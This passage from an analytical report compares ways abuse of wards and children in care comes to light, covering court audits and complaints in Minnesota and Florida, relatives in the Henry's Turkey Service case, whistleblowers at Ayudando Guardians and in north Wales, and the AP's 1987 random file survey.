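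Many of the reports contained very little. Some guardians described the ward's condition only as "No changes" or "happy", and others left the description out. Of the judges who answered, 12% said the reports always contained enough information to judge whether a ward was getting adequate medical care, and another 51% said they often did. One judge thought the best thing about a report was that the guardian had filed it, since "at least you know people are still alive". A former guardian told the evaluators that it would have been easy to manipulate the reports.

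Guardians filed 74 of the 260 reports, just under 30%, by the due date. The chief justice and the state court administrator disputed this count in a reply printed with the evaluation, saying that the law allows 30 days after the anniversary of the appointment. Counting reports filed within those 30 days raises the share to about 55%. They added that most of the cases dated from before June 2023, when each judicial district got a central team to follow up on late reports.

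The evaluators called the courts' approach "largely reactive". One judge explained that the court assumes "everything is fine" until it learns otherwise. The courts defended this on principle, saying that judges must stay neutral and may not investigate facts outside the record, and that in other kinds of cases someone else is responsible for bringing them the evidence. Most of these wards have no one with that responsibility. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor objected that a system that relies on wards and their friends to speak up will fail wards who can't speak or have no friends.

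Courts in the same state thus find many problems when they check money but very few when they check care, probably because the evidence differs. When a guardian takes cash from an account, the bank has a record that the court can request. When a guardian never takes the ward to a dentist, there is no such record, and the court relies mainly on information from the guardian responsible for the neglect.

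Minnesota's courts have a federal grant to try random audits of guardianship cases, in which auditors will look for abuse, neglect and unmet needs. Random selection would help show what happens in cases nobody has complained about. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's later *Recommendation Updates* lists the office's proposal for a wider system of reviews as "not implemented". The courts agreed that more formal review would be useful but said they lacked the staff and resources.

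Florida's state office for professional guardians was doing less when state auditors examined its work between July 2022 and January 2024. It had 566 professional guardians on its register. According to the Miami Herald's *Florida’s elderly guardians operate with little oversight, ‘shocking’ state audit finds*, its routine oversight consisted of an optional questionnaire for guardians renewing their registration. Guardians who filled it in gave basic details and swore that they did their work "with reasonable skill". Nobody at the office verified or analysed the answers. The deputy auditor general compared this to students "grading their own tests" and told legislators that the office had in some respects got worse since a similar audit four years earlier.

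In the same period the office received 174 complaints about professional guardians. A count of the office's cases by how they were detected would show far more from complaints than from routine review, but only because the office did no real reviewing. The head of the department responsible accepted that the office needed a better monitoring tool and promised one by the end of the budget year.

### Complaints that investigators could not confirm

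Routine review might still compare well with outside reports if most outside reports are wrong. In one state in the interview study, statewide fraud investigators found that the guardian had broken a law or a standard of practice in 13% (about 234) of 1,800 allegations against professional guardians. The violations ranged from technical accounting errors to theft and manslaughter, but the great majority were technical and led to a letter of concern or a similar sanction. Eight professional guardians lost their cases over a five-year period.

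Another interviewee told Teaster and colleagues that 86% of allegations against certified guardians in their state could not be substantiated. This may well be the same state where 13% were upheld, since the two figures add up to almost 100%, so they should count as one piece of evidence. The interviewee said the 86% included both allegations that the facts contradicted and allegations for which investigators could not collect enough evidence. An allegation that a guardian pinched a woman who no longer speaks would probably be among the 86% whether or not it was true.

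Minnesota substantiated a larger share of complaints. Its state court administrator began taking complaints about guardians in July 2022 and had received 245 by June 2024. About a third came from people who provide care to the ward, a quarter from wards themselves and another quarter from relatives. The office had closed 125 complaints, 81 of them after a full investigation, and had substantiated 28, which is 35% of those it fully investigated and 22% of those it closed. These figures are not directly comparable with the 13%, because Minnesota counts a complaint as substantiated if a single allegation in it holds up, while the other state counted each allegation separately.

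Wards make up a surprisingly large share of the complainants, given that courts have found them unable to manage their own affairs. This confirms that many wards can say what is wrong, but it doesn't measure how many others could not.

So most outside reports about guardians are not confirmed when checked, which makes them an unreliable sign of abuse by the test set out at the start. They may still be useful. A third state's commission for professional guardians received 15 to 20 complaints a year and, over the past few years, revoked certifications because of six to eight of them. If "few" means three, between 10% and 18% of complaints led to a guardian losing certification. Minnesota's auditors give a level 4 rating, which indicates only a concern, in about 12% of audits. Nothing here suggests that complaints waste more of an investigator's time than scheduled audits do.

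Slow investigations are a more practical weakness. As complaints accumulated, Minnesota's average time to close one rose from 67 days in 2022 to 187 days in the first half of 2024. The courts have since added staff, and the legislature's evaluators now list their recommendation on timely investigations as implemented.

### Findings that go nowhere

After an auditor or investigator finds a problem, a judge still has to believe the finding and act on it. An interviewee in a state with an advanced case management system told Teaster and colleagues that judges had approved accountings that the state's auditors had flagged. The auditors could only make recommendations, and they did not hear what happened after they sent a report to the local court. The interviewee was frustrated but could not say how often judges approved flagged accountings, because the system did not record it. Judges may sometimes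 have had a good reason, such as a receipt that turned up at the hearing.

Evaluators in Minnesota were able to use the files to trace how judges responded to substantiated complaints. Of the 28 complaints, one was about a child's guardian and the other 27 concerned 16 guardians of adults. In four of those 16 cases, the judge took clear action, such as removing the guardian or appointing a lawyer to investigate. In five more, a judge had dealt with the problem before the investigation ended. In the remaining seven, the judge either did nothing or took no action that the evaluators could identify. In three of the 16 cases, there was no sign that a judge had read the investigator's findings, one of which was that a guardian had stopped a ward from having medically necessary tests.

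Neither the law nor the courts' own rules specify what Minnesota's judges should do with such a finding. In the evaluators' survey, 58% of judges said it was unclear or only somewhat clear how they should respond. They may also have nobody to replace the guardian. One guardian attended a hearing about a missing report but still did not file it. After the guardian missed two later hearings, the court issued an arrest warrant in March 2024. Eleven months later, the report was 17 months overdue, the police had not made an arrest, and the same person was still the ward's only guardian.

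Courts also miss information held by other agencies. Interviewees from only five states told Teaster and her colleagues that Adult Protective Services contacts the court when it receives a report about a guardian. Others said that this depended on the county or generally did not happen, and one said a court might not know that an investigation was under way. None described the police contacting a court about a guardian. In Minnesota, a court might not learn that county investigators had substantiated abuse until the guardian's next background check, which the law requires every five years.

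Guardians may remain in place even after a criminal conviction. In early 2023 a Minnesota ward and members of the ward's care team sent the courts five complaints about a guardian who did not respond to them. An investigator found that the guardian had pleaded guilty in 2021 to financially exploiting a vulnerable adult and had since tried to resign from every case, but was still the appointed guardian of seven people. In November 2023 the investigator recommended a hearing to appoint someone else. The guardian did not attend the court-ordered hearings. The judge and court staff emailed about removing the guardian that December, but the guardian was still in place in February 2025.

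## Relatives: the Henry's Turkey Service case in Iowa

Relatives were probably the first to notice the abuse in only one of GAO's twenty cases, and they made about a quarter of the complaints to Minnesota's courts. In the Iowa case, however, a woman realised that her brother had almost no savings after decades of full-time work, although a federal agency had reviewed reports on his money every year and seen no problem.

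### One company controlled the work, the housing and the money

Hill Country Farms, a Texas company that did business as Henry's Turkey Service, began working with men with intellectual disabilities in the 1960s. In the late 1970s it agreed to supply them as workers to a turkey processing plant in West Liberty, Iowa. It housed them a few miles away in Atalissa, in a converted schoolhouse known as the bunkhouse. When state officials closed the building in February 2009, 21 men still lived there, most of them in their 50s and 60s.

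The company controlled the men's benefits because the Social Security Administration had made it their representative payee, and the rest of their lives as their employer and landlord. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, later sued the company. According to the EEOC's *Brief of the U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Appellee*, supervisors decided what the men ate, when they worked, whether they could leave the bunkhouse and whether they saw a doctor. A guardian with full powers makes much the same decisions, but this was not a court guardianship.

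The benefits went into bank accounts in Texas. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *EEOC v. Henry's Turkey Service*, a company officer was the payee on all the accounts and the only person with access. The company said it used the money to reimburse itself for room, board and "in kind care". It paid each man $65 a month for at least 35 hours of work a week, or about 43 cents an hour.

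Supervisors hit and kicked the men for working too slowly, and handcuffed one of them to his bed. One man had to work for two weeks with a broken kneecap. A former fire marshal who had inspected at least 2,500 buildings testified that fire safety at the bunkhouse was "probably the worst I had ever seen". A couple who had looked after the men told a state hearing that they had been ordered to spend less on groceries, according to The Gazette's *State outlines alleged labor violations in Atalissa case* (2010). Some of the men were malnourished.

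### Eighty dollars in savings

One of the workers, Keith Brown, had a sister in Arkansas, Sherri Brown. She told the Des Moines Register that he had $80 in savings after decades with the company, according to the news story *Disabled men put to work at Iowa plant for decades*. Relatives also showed the newspaper payroll records showing that in January 2009 the company took $487 from Keith Brown's pay for room and board and another $572 for "kind care".

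The company paid $600 a month for the whole building, according to ProPublica's summary of the Register's reporting. If all 21 men paid what Keith Brown paid, the company collected more than $10,000 a month for room and board. The men's building had boarded-up windows, space heaters and cockroaches.

Sherri Brown also took the matter to the EEOC, and Claims Journal's *Federal Report* (2010) identifies her as the original complainant. But she may not have been the first to report it. In February 2009, someone called a state hotline to report suspected abuse, and Radio Iowa described the caller only as a tipster. The Register was investigating at about the same time, and its work helped bring state and federal authorities to the bunkhouse. It isn't clear whether Sherri Brown, a reporter or someone else made the call, or whether she had gone to the EEOC by then.

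The official documents don't establish who raised the first alarm. The EEOC's brief deals with what the company did, and Social Security's inspector general starts from the news reports. The alarm came from a relative, a journalist or an unknown caller, not from Social Security's annual paperwork. Relatives also supplied at least some of the evidence.

The state closed the bunkhouse on Saturday, two days after the call. By the following Tuesday the men were in a care facility in Waterloo, and by 27 February Social Security had appointed new payees for all 26 people whose benefits the company handled, including six in Texas. The Kansas group home had stayed open for almost five years after the sighting from the school bus. Iowa's officials probably moved faster because the state fire marshal could close a dangerous building without first proving who had taken the men's money. The company was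 already winding down its Iowa operation, so the rescue came near the end of about thirty years of exploitation.

### What officials had already heard

*The Social Security Administration's Oversight of Employer Representative Payees* (2010), by the agency's Office of the Inspector General, lists the agency's dealings with the company over those thirty years. None began with a complaint, but they gave officials information that could have warned them. The EEOC's brief adds an incident at the plant.

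| Date | What people knew | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| December 1979 | Social Security staff advised the company on room and board in relation to wages, and knew that the men both lived and worked there | Notice: staff dealt with it as a question about benefits |
| February 1984 | Social Security described the men's work and supervision in order to calculate their disability-related work expenses | Notice: same reason |
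| April 1997 | Social Security staff met company staff and learned that the men earned $65 a month or less and paid a flat fee for room and board | Notice: nobody treated the pay as a sign of exploitation |
| Every year | The company filed a report on each man's benefits | Notice: staff saw no problems in the reports |
| Before the closure (no date given) | The plant learned that a company supervisor was abusing one of the men, banned him from the premises and told the company | Report: the brief mentions no report to any authority |

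After the plant's warning, the company interviewed the supervisor but not the victim. It kept the supervisor on at the bunkhouse, where he continued to hit and kick the men.

The 1997 meeting is the hardest to excuse. Social Security staff learned that men working full time earned $65 a month or less, which is at least as alarming as $80 in savings. But the staff were there to explain the company's reporting duties and answer its questions.

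Social Security never visited the company to review it as a payee. Before June 2000, the agency made such visits only to state mental institutions. A 2004 law required periodic visits to certain kinds of payee, but the company fell below the threshold of 50 beneficiaries. The company wrote its own annual reports, so they had the same weakness as a guardian's accounting.

Iowa's records may be missing earlier warnings. When the state rejected an abuse report at intake, it kept the report for only six months, according to the Governor's Task Force on Dependent Adults with Mental Retardation's *Final Report* (2009). If someone had called about the bunkhouse in 2005 and an intake worker had rejected the report, the state would have had no record of it by 2009. The lack of records therefore doesn't show whether families stayed silent or complained without success.

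The task force also found that state and federal agencies needed to share more information. Federal law allowed employers with certificates to pay disabled workers less than the minimum wage, and ProPublica's *Abuse Raises Question About Law for Disabled Workers* reported that the company had taken advantage of this. The task force wanted the US Department of Labor to give Iowa's labour commissioner access to information about certificate holders in the state. Without that information, a state official who knew about the bunkhouse might not have known what the workers were paid.

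### A $240 million verdict and a $1.6 million judgment

The EEOC sued in April 2011 on behalf of 32 men over events between 2007 and 2009. The judge ruled in 2012 that the men were as productive as other workers at the plant and should have earned between $11.48 and $12.13 an hour. He awarded them about $1.37 million for wage discrimination, or roughly $43,000 each on average, for at most two years of work.

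On 1 May 2013 a jury awarded the men $240 million, or $7.5 million each, for discrimination and abuse. The EEOC's *Jury Awards $240 Million for Long-Term Abuse of Workers with Intellectual Disabilities* (2013) called it the largest verdict in the agency's history. But the jurors did not know that federal law capped these damages at $50,000 per man, and the judge reduced the award to $1.6 million. An appeals court upheld the judgment in 2014.

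In a separate case, the Department of Labor had already won a ruling for $1.76 million in back wages and damages. Sherri Brown had told the Associated Press that she wanted the people responsible "held criminally responsible". Iowa decided against criminal charges in 2011, reasoning that the civil penalties would hold the company to account, according to the Associated Press' *No charges over disabled workers in turkey plant* (2011).

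The men then had to wait for the money. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, company officers had transferred many of their assets to their children and other heirs. In September 2015 a federal judge overrode a confidential land settlement that would have sent about $600,000 to the heirs, and redirected the money towards the judgment. The EEOC had already collected $272,000, so this brought the men's total to $872,000. By December 2017 the EEOC expected the total to reach about $1.7 million, or about $53,000 a man.

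### What a relative can see

Sherri Brown could tell that $80 was too little because she knew her brother had worked for decades. Social Security's form, by contrast, covered only the previous twelve months. And some of the men received Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for people with very few assets, so a low balance would have looked normal to an official reading the form.

A relative can make this kind of comparison with things other than money. A daughter may know that her mother always wore her hearing aids, or was never afraid of men, and may notice on one visit that this has changed. A court visitor meeting the mother for the first time could take her silence for dementia, because the visitor has nothing to compare it with unless the file records what she used to be like.

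Relatives can also ask about any part of a person's life. In Atalissa, Social Security was responsible for benefits, labour officials for pay and the fire marshal for locked exits. Each could do its job and still miss the abuse, because pay of $65 a month and a flat fee for board look much worse alongside untreated injuries and a padlocked door. A sister can ask her brother about all of these in one phone call, if he can get to a telephone and feels free to talk.

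Relatives can also keep pursuing a case after an official has closed it. A reviewer with hundreds of other cases has less reason to look into one man's wages for over a year. When the EEOC sent Sherri Brown its report in 2010, she gave it to the Register. According to Radio Iowa, the EEOC concluded that the company had siphoned off at least $1 million of the men's pay.

But relatives can only contest a decision if someone tells them about it. A sister who hears nothing may reasonably assume that an investigator is on the way. Iowa's task force had a plan to send everyone who reported abuse a written notice saying whether the state had accepted or rejected the report, which suggests that the state had not been doing this reliably.

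### Distance, inheritance and relatives who steal

The same case is also evidence against relying on relatives. Dozens of men worked for the company in Iowa over three decades, and if families reliably noticed and reported abuse, one family should have got the bunkhouse closed in the 1980s. The 21 men who remained in 2009 all came from Texas and had lived in Iowa for at least 20 years. Relatives who seldom visit have to rely on phone calls and what the carers tell them, and they may be grateful to a company that gives a disabled son a job and a home. Some wards have no relatives who could report abuse, so a count of detected cases will tend to miss them.

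A guardian can make the distance worse by refusing visits. A payee has no such legal power, but the company in Atalissa controlled when the men left the bunkhouse and punished some of them by keeping them in their rooms. A relative who can't see the ward can't compare how he is now with how he was before. She can then complain mostly about being kept out, and the guardian can reply that her visits upset the ward.

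A relative who expects to inherit has a good reason to watch the ward's bank balance. She has less reason to object when a guardian spends too little on food, dental care or a better nursing home, because she may eventually inherit the savings. Her financial interest may help expose theft but not neglect. It also gives the guardian an easy way to discredit her, even when she is right.

Sometimes the relatives are themselves the abusers. At least four of GAO's twenty cases involved a son or a niece, and some of the people Teaster and her colleagues interviewed linked most potential fraud to family guardians, though most guardians are relatives. A court can't take reassurance from a lack of family complaints when the only relative in touch with the ward is her guardian.

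A modest share of Minnesota's complaints came from relatives, but nobody has published how many of the wards had relatives in contact with them. Relatives may therefore still report a large share of the abuse they are in a position to see.

Officials also reduce the number of independent relatives when they appoint one as payee. Social Security's preference lists for choosing a payee include parents and other relatives who have custody of the beneficiary or show strong concern, since a caring relative is often the best person to manage the money. But a daughter who becomes her mother's payee can no longer act as an outside check, so someone else has to notice if she starts taking the money.

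## Whistleblowers: Ayudando Guardians and the children's homes of north Wales

Staff often spend more time with a ward or a child in care than relatives do, and some of them also see the accounts, so they have better evidence than an outsider but more to lose by using it. In GAO's District of Columbia case, the attorney fired a series of secretaries who had noticed that something was wrong with a ward's account. Two much larger cases, a guardianship company in New Mexico and the children's homes of north Wales, help explain when an insider's knowledge leads to action.

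### Ayudando: forged bank statements

Susan Harris founded Ayudando Guardians in Albuquerque in 2004. The company acted as guardian, conservator or representative payee for hundreds of people with special needs. Harris was its president and 95% owner. Sharon Moore owned the other 5% and ran the finances. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2017), a grand jury accused the two women, Harris's husband William and her son Craig Young of stealing from clients between about November 2006 and July 2017. All four later pleaded guilty.

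They moved money from clients' trust accounts into two company accounts, "Petty Cash" and "Client Reimbursement", and spent it from there. Between 2010 and 2017 they put more than $4 million towards a shared American Express bill, which included Caribbean cruises. They also spent about $305,000 on a private box at the University of New Mexico's basketball arena and related costs, and used 83 cheques to pay Young's mortgage. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Mexico, called it an $11 million scheme in *Part-owner and chief financial officer of Ayudando Guardians sentenced to 20 years*.

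Each year the Department of Veterans Affairs required a statement of every client's income, spending and assets, with supporting bank statements. Moore forged both. The grand jury listed ten clients whose accounts she had claimed, mostly in 2016, held a total of about $1.78 million. They actually held about $72,000. She had reported $483,151 for one client who had $2,842, and another client's account was overdrawn.

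Such forgery could also deceive auditors like Minnesota's, who get the bank statements from the conservator. Requesting the balances directly from the bank would have exposed the theft from all ten clients.

The indictment describes what Ayudando sent to the veterans' agency but not what it filed with the courts that appointed it, so it doesn't explain how the company avoided detection by those courts. Harris also sent New Mexico's Office of Guardianship a proposal with many false statements, including that one of the other defendants was a nationally certified guardian.

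The defendants also refilled some empty accounts with money from other clients. If a niece had complained that her uncle's savings were missing, the defendants could have replaced them with another client's money, most safely that of someone with no relatives to complain. Complaints from relatives might then have shifted the losses to other clients without exposing the theft.

### Who raised the alarm at Ayudando

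US marshals took over the company on 19 July 2017, when federal officials announced the first indictment, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2017). The FBI and the Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators had led the investigation. Neither the later indictment nor the announcement of Moore's sentence identifies the person or agency that first alerted the investigators. It may well have been an employee, but those two documents don't support counting Ayudando as a success for whistleblowers, the veterans' agency or any other detection route.

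The indictment is more useful on what employees could know. Only Harris and Moore could check client balances, follow activity on the accounts or start a payment. In August 2014 they made themselves the only signatories on every client account. The four defendants also made up the whole board, so a worried employee had no uninvolved director to tell. She would have had to go to an outside authority with whatever she had noticed, perhaps some late rent payments and her boss's frequent cruises.

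In March 2017, four months before the marshals arrived, Moore and the Harrises applied for a $250,000 bank loan, supposedly to expand the business but really to pay back clients. This suggests that the shortfall in the accounts was getting harder to hide.

Once investigators had the real balances, they didn't need to rely on the word of an informant or a client. The court sentenced Moore to 20 years in prison in March 2020. The Harrises were due to be sentenced at the same hearing but did not turn up, and the judge issued warrants for their arrest. In July 2021, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General (2021), Susan Harris received 47 years and William Harris 15. The judges ordered restitution of everything stolen. The Department of Veterans Affairs and the Social Security Administration were also working to replace stolen benefits, but clients who had lost private savings depended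 on the marshals finding enough assets to sell.

### What Alison Taylor reported

Gwynedd and Clwyd were neighbouring county councils in north Wales that ran children's homes and placed children with foster parents. Alison Taylor worked for Gwynedd. In an interview with Morrison, in *Alison Taylor*, she recalled seeing a colleague slap three teenage girls in about 1976, when she was deputy head of the council's assessment centre. She reported it, and the colleague went on sick leave and never came back. This seems to have been the most effective report she made to her employer.

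From 1982 she ran Ty Newydd, a home in Bangor for 12 children aged 5 to 18. Children who had moved there from other homes told her what had happened to them and to others, so she learned about several homes. The solicitor Graham Ritchie lists her reports in *Protection of the rights of children*. In 1984 she wrote to the county's director of social services about an assault, but the director did not investigate. She reported further assaults in July 1985 and February 1986, and the response to the last report was that she was making trouble unnecessarily.

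Taylor described some of the other responses to her reports at a public inquiry in 1997, and Dobson's press report, *At last, Alison Taylor tells how she exposed years of child abuse*, covered her evidence. After she reported an assault involving an alleged head injury, she received an insurance claim for the boy and a phone call from a care worker who said "we thought you were our friend". When a girl alleged that a staff member was having sex with her and Taylor passed this on, the girl was moved and later ended up in a secure hospital unit. Taylor believed this was to keep her quiet. As far as she knew, nobody investigated the man.

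In 1986 Taylor took her concerns to a councillor, the police and the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. She gave the police the names of six children. That October a councillor described her as a "blatant troublemaker", and on 1 December the director wrote that trust between her and her colleagues had broken down. The council suspended her in January 1987 and then dismissed her. She later reached an agreement with the council at an industrial tribunal.

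In 1991 Taylor gave the police a dossier of 75 allegations, and a newspaper published an exposé. The police began a major investigation in Clwyd that year. In 1996 the government ordered a public inquiry under Sir Ronald Waterhouse, a retired High Court judge. The inquiry heard evidence from 575 witnesses and cost £13 million, according to The Independent. Its report came out in February 2000, more than 13 years after Taylor went to the police and about 24 years after her first report.

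### What the Waterhouse inquiry found

*Waterhouse Inquiry* (2014), from the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association (LCCSA), reprints the inquiry's conclusions. Waterhouse and his colleagues concluded that Taylor had been right "in general terms", and that there would have been no public inquiry into Gwynedd without her complaints about Nefyn Dodd, who ran the Ty'r Felin home. They found frequent physical abuse at Ty'r Felin while Dodd was in charge, between 1978 and 1990, and named him as one of the two worst offenders. Of about 120 former residents of Gwynedd's homes who complained to the police, 58 accused him.

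The Waterhouse inquiry found widespread sexual abuse of boys in Clwyd between 1974 and 1990, but no persistent sexual abuse in Gwynedd's council homes. Two senior officers at Bryn Estyn, a home in Clwyd, had abused boys for years. They were Peter Howarth and Stephen Norris. Staff gossiped about the "flat list" of boys whom Howarth invited to his flat, and the principal threatened to dismiss anyone who spread the rumours.

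Taylor had spent almost three months at Bryn Estyn. She told Morrison that when she asked about the list, everyone "clammed up" and her colleagues began to freeze her out. She decided to keep quiet unless she found the right person to tell, and she never found one. If someone as persistent as Taylor could be discouraged from speaking, it is not surprising that others said nothing.

The children had even less chance of getting help. None of the homes the inquiry examined in detail had a complaints procedure between 1974 and 1991, and there was no procedure for worried staff either. Few children complained. Adults generally discouraged those who did, and kept very poor records of what they said. Waterhouse noted two exceptions. Long-term residents of a home called Park House felt freer to complain, and at Cartrefle, where Norris had gone on abusing boys after leaving Bryn Estyn, a boy told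 a sympathetic member of staff. The police arrested Norris in June 1990, and his first convictions followed.

Some children ran away instead. Taylor remembered a boy who ran away after a colleague cancelled the boy's promised visit home. When staff got him back, the colleague hit him and told him to kneel and lick his shoes. Waterhouse recommended that police officers ask runaways why they had left, and not automatically return them to the home.

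Regulations from 1972 required someone to visit each council home at least once a month and write a report. Waterhouse found that visits by councillors and senior officials were grossly inadequate, that social workers visited irregularly, and that statutory reviews of each child were too often "paper exercises" carried out without the child present.

But others besides Taylor had also found problems. Both councils received a series of critical reports on individual homes and failed to respond to them. The police had also caught offenders, and Ritchie counts five convictions of care workers between 1974 and 1980 and five more for sexual offences against children in care between 1981 and 1989. The councils treated each case as closed once the offender was convicted, or at least never asked whether the cases had something in common.

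Between 1994 and 1996 John Jillings, a former director of social services, led an internal inquiry for Clwyd council that found extensive abuse. According to IICSA, the national inquiry into child sexual abuse, the council never published his full report, partly because its insurer warned that publication might invalidate its cover. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (2000), an MP said that publishing this and an earlier report on Cartrefle might have exposed the abuse much sooner. That seems doubtful for the Jillings report, because the police had already been investigating for about three years when he started. Waterhouse thought it unfair to blame Clwyd for not publishing, given the police investigation and the council's contract with its insurer.

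Waterhouse could also be too cautious. He and his colleagues heard allegations against Gordon Anglesea, a retired police superintendent who had won libel damages over them in 1994, and were not persuaded that the libel jury had been wrong. In October 2016 Anglesea was convicted of sexually abusing two teenage boys (Hencke, 2017). So even after an inquiry that took three years and cost £13 million, "not proved" did not mean that the accused was innocent, and complaints about guardians that state investigators could not substantiate may likewise be true.

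### Foster homes had no colleagues to object

Complaints about foster homes in Clwyd were comparatively rare, yet the inquiry found major sexual abuse in five of them. Courts convicted the offenders in four cases, and the fifth man killed himself before his trial. In Gwynedd, the inquiry found sexual and physical abuse in a small number of foster homes. One foster father there received ten years in prison in 1993 for rape and other offences against a child whom Clwyd had placed with him.

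Social services sometimes had the information they needed. In 1988 the Clwyd department learned that a foster father, Roger Saint, had a conviction, but it took no appropriate action. It had relied on a police check from 1978 without knowing how limited that check was, and in 1982 it failed to make another when a London council asked for one. In Gwynedd, the inquiry criticised social workers for many breaches of good practice in handling complaints of physical abuse from a foster child known as M. A court convicted M's foster father and one of his sons only in 1993, many years after the assaults.

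Taylor could report what happened in children's homes because she worked in them and children moved between them. A foster home has no night staff, deputy or new recruits who might find its practices strange. The other adults there are usually the foster parent's family. The social worker is the closest to an insider, but Waterhouse found that social workers monitored individual foster placements in Gwynedd inadequately and that there was confusion about who was responsible. The small number of complaints about foster homes is therefore weak evidence that they were safer than the residential homes.

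### Why Taylor was not believed

Comparing Taylor only with Ayudando would be misleading, because the source of the alarm about Ayudando is unknown. The Cartrefle staff member is a better comparison.

| Step | Ayudando | Taylor in Gwynedd | Cartrefle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Unknown | Taylor saw some assaults, and children told her of others | A boy told a member of staff |
| Report | Unknown | To her managers, then a councillor, the police and the prime minister | The boy's complaint led to a police investigation |
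| Be believed | Federal investigators accepted the evidence by July 2017 | Managers and police largely dismissed her in the 1980s; the inquiry vindicated her in 2000 | Police investigated thoroughly in 1990 |
| Act | Marshals took over the company when officials announced the charges | The council dismissed Taylor; the government ordered an inquiry in 1996 | Police arrested Norris in June 1990 |

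Taylor's evidence was fairly specific. She had dates, a written memorandum and the names of six children. The police investigated her complaints between 1986 and 1988, but Waterhouse called their work "sluggish and shallow". The team was too small and did not seize relevant documents or liaise with social services. Officers from the same force then handled the Cartrefle complaint thoroughly, so the quality of the investigation explains part of the difference between the two cases.

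The position of the accused probably explains more. Gwynedd had promoted Dodd until he controlled all the county's community homes, and Waterhouse found that Dodd was accountable only to himself. To believe Taylor, her managers would have had to accept that they had put the wrong man in charge of every home. At Cartrefle, a boy complained about one officer, Norris, and investigators could pursue him without first deciding that the whole service had failed.

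By Lupia and McCubbins' reasoning, Taylor's willingness to risk her job should have made her more credible, but the council drew the opposite conclusion. Her complaints angered her colleagues, and the council then cited the breakdown in relations as a reason to remove her. Almost any persistent whistleblower can be discredited this way, because accusing colleagues usually damages relations with them.

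The type of evidence mattered too. At Ayudando, the bank held an independent record of the theft. In Gwynedd, a sceptical manager could set a child's account against an adult's denial, and could dismiss Taylor as repeating gossip because she had often heard about the abuse second-hand. The police and the inquiry had evidence comparable to a bank record only after dozens of former residents made similar statements, and somebody had to find those residents first.

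### Tips and audits in company fraud

Researchers have better counts of who exposes company fraud than of who exposes abuse in guardianship. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for about 17% of cases, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets (7%). Journalists and regulators of particular industries accounted for about 13% each. No single group dominated, and people whose job was not to check the accounts exposed most of the frauds.

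The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members about cases of employees and managers stealing from their own organisations. In *Occupational Fraud 2024*, 43% of the cases came to light through a tip, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Routine checks found 30% of the cases: internal audits found 14%, management reviews 13% and external audits 3%.

Both studies support the claim about outsiders and insiders, but only by analogy. Shareholders can read the accounts, sell their shares and sue. Customers and suppliers notice when a company cheats them, and they make up a large part of the other tips in the fraud examiners' survey. A ward with dementia may do none of these things. A large company has thousands of employees who might see wrongdoing, whereas Ruth's nephew, in the earlier example, works alone and has no employees who could report him.

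The low figure for external audits is a poor guide to what audits of guardians could find, because company audits also differ from court audits. An external auditor samples a large firm's transactions to judge whether its accounts are broadly right, and can miss a theft that is small compared with the firm's turnover. A court auditor in Minnesota, by contrast, may check every withdrawal from one ward's account. Like GAO's list, both studies also include only frauds that somebody detected.

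### Protection for staff who report

British care workers now have a protection that Taylor lacked. Under the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, a worker can seek compensation at an employment tribunal if her employer dismisses or punishes her for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing. In the United States, a 2010 federal law requires staff at most nursing homes and other federally funded long-term care facilities to report a reasonable suspicion of a crime against a resident, and forbids the facility to retaliate. The law does not cover guardians' offices, so a bookkeeper at a company like Ayudando would need to rely on other federal or state laws.

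These laws mostly help a worker after she has suffered for reporting. Taylor reached an agreement with her employer, but it did nothing for the children at Ty'r Felin, because a tribunal decides whether an employer treated a worker lawfully and has no power to inspect a children's home. Waterhouse recommended that every council set up procedures for staff to raise concerns without fear of reprisals, keep the accused out of the handling of complaints, and consider making it a disciplinary offence not to report suspected abuse by a colleague. He also warned in 2000 that staff might still be discouraged from whistleblowing despite the new procedures.

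He also proposed appointing children's complaints officers who did not manage the staff complained about, but councils were slow to do so. Three years after his report, most children in residential care in Wales still had no such officer to speak to in confidence, according to Community Care.

Little direct evidence shows that legal protection makes care workers more likely to report abuse, or their managers more likely to believe them. The evidence for paying people who report fraud is somewhat better. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who sues over fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed about 41% of the frauds in health care, where such lawsuits are common because the government pays many of the bills, compared with about 14% in industries where they are not common. Health care may differ from other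 industries in other ways, but the gap is large. Such rewards would do little for most wards, because a guardian who empties a private savings account has not defrauded the government, and reporting that someone is hitting a child recovers no money.

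## Journalists: from the 1987 Associated Press survey to New York in 2024

A newspaper published its exposé of the north Wales children's homes in 1991, about five years after Alison Taylor went to the police. Reporters often cover abuse that late because they wait for an insider or a relative to bring them a story. In 1987, staff at the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, instead pulled guardianship files at random from courts in every state and recorded their contents.

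### How the Associated Press read 2,200 files

The Associated Press investigation took a year and involved 67 reporters and editors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Move Under Way to Reform Laws Covering Guardianship of Elderly*. They examined more than 2,200 files, dating back to 1980, and interviewed hundreds of wards, guardians, lawyers and judges. The agency entered a standardised report on each case into a database so it could count files from different states in the same way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Analysis Yields Portrait of Elderly Wards*. The series ran from 20 to 25 September 1987.

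| What the reporters found | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Accountings missing or incomplete | 48% |
| Nothing filed after the order appointing the guardian | 13% |
| At least one report on the ward's condition | 16% |
| No lawyer for the proposed ward | 44% |
| No medical evidence | 34% |
| No sign that a hearing had taken place | 25% |
| Gifts paid for out of the ward's estate | 4% |

The AP sampled files whether or not anyone had complained. If the reporters chose courthouses as fairly as they chose files, a sample of this size puts the true share of missing or incomplete accountings within about two percentage points of 48%. GAO could not have made such an estimate from its hand-picked cases.

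But the AP was measuring missing paperwork, and a guardian who files nothing may still look after his mother well. Some of the 48% may not have broken any rule, because the AP found that only 45 states required regular accountings. The follow-up story in early 1988 also reported that two-thirds of wards had no lawyer at their hearings, without explaining why this differed from the earlier figure of 44%.

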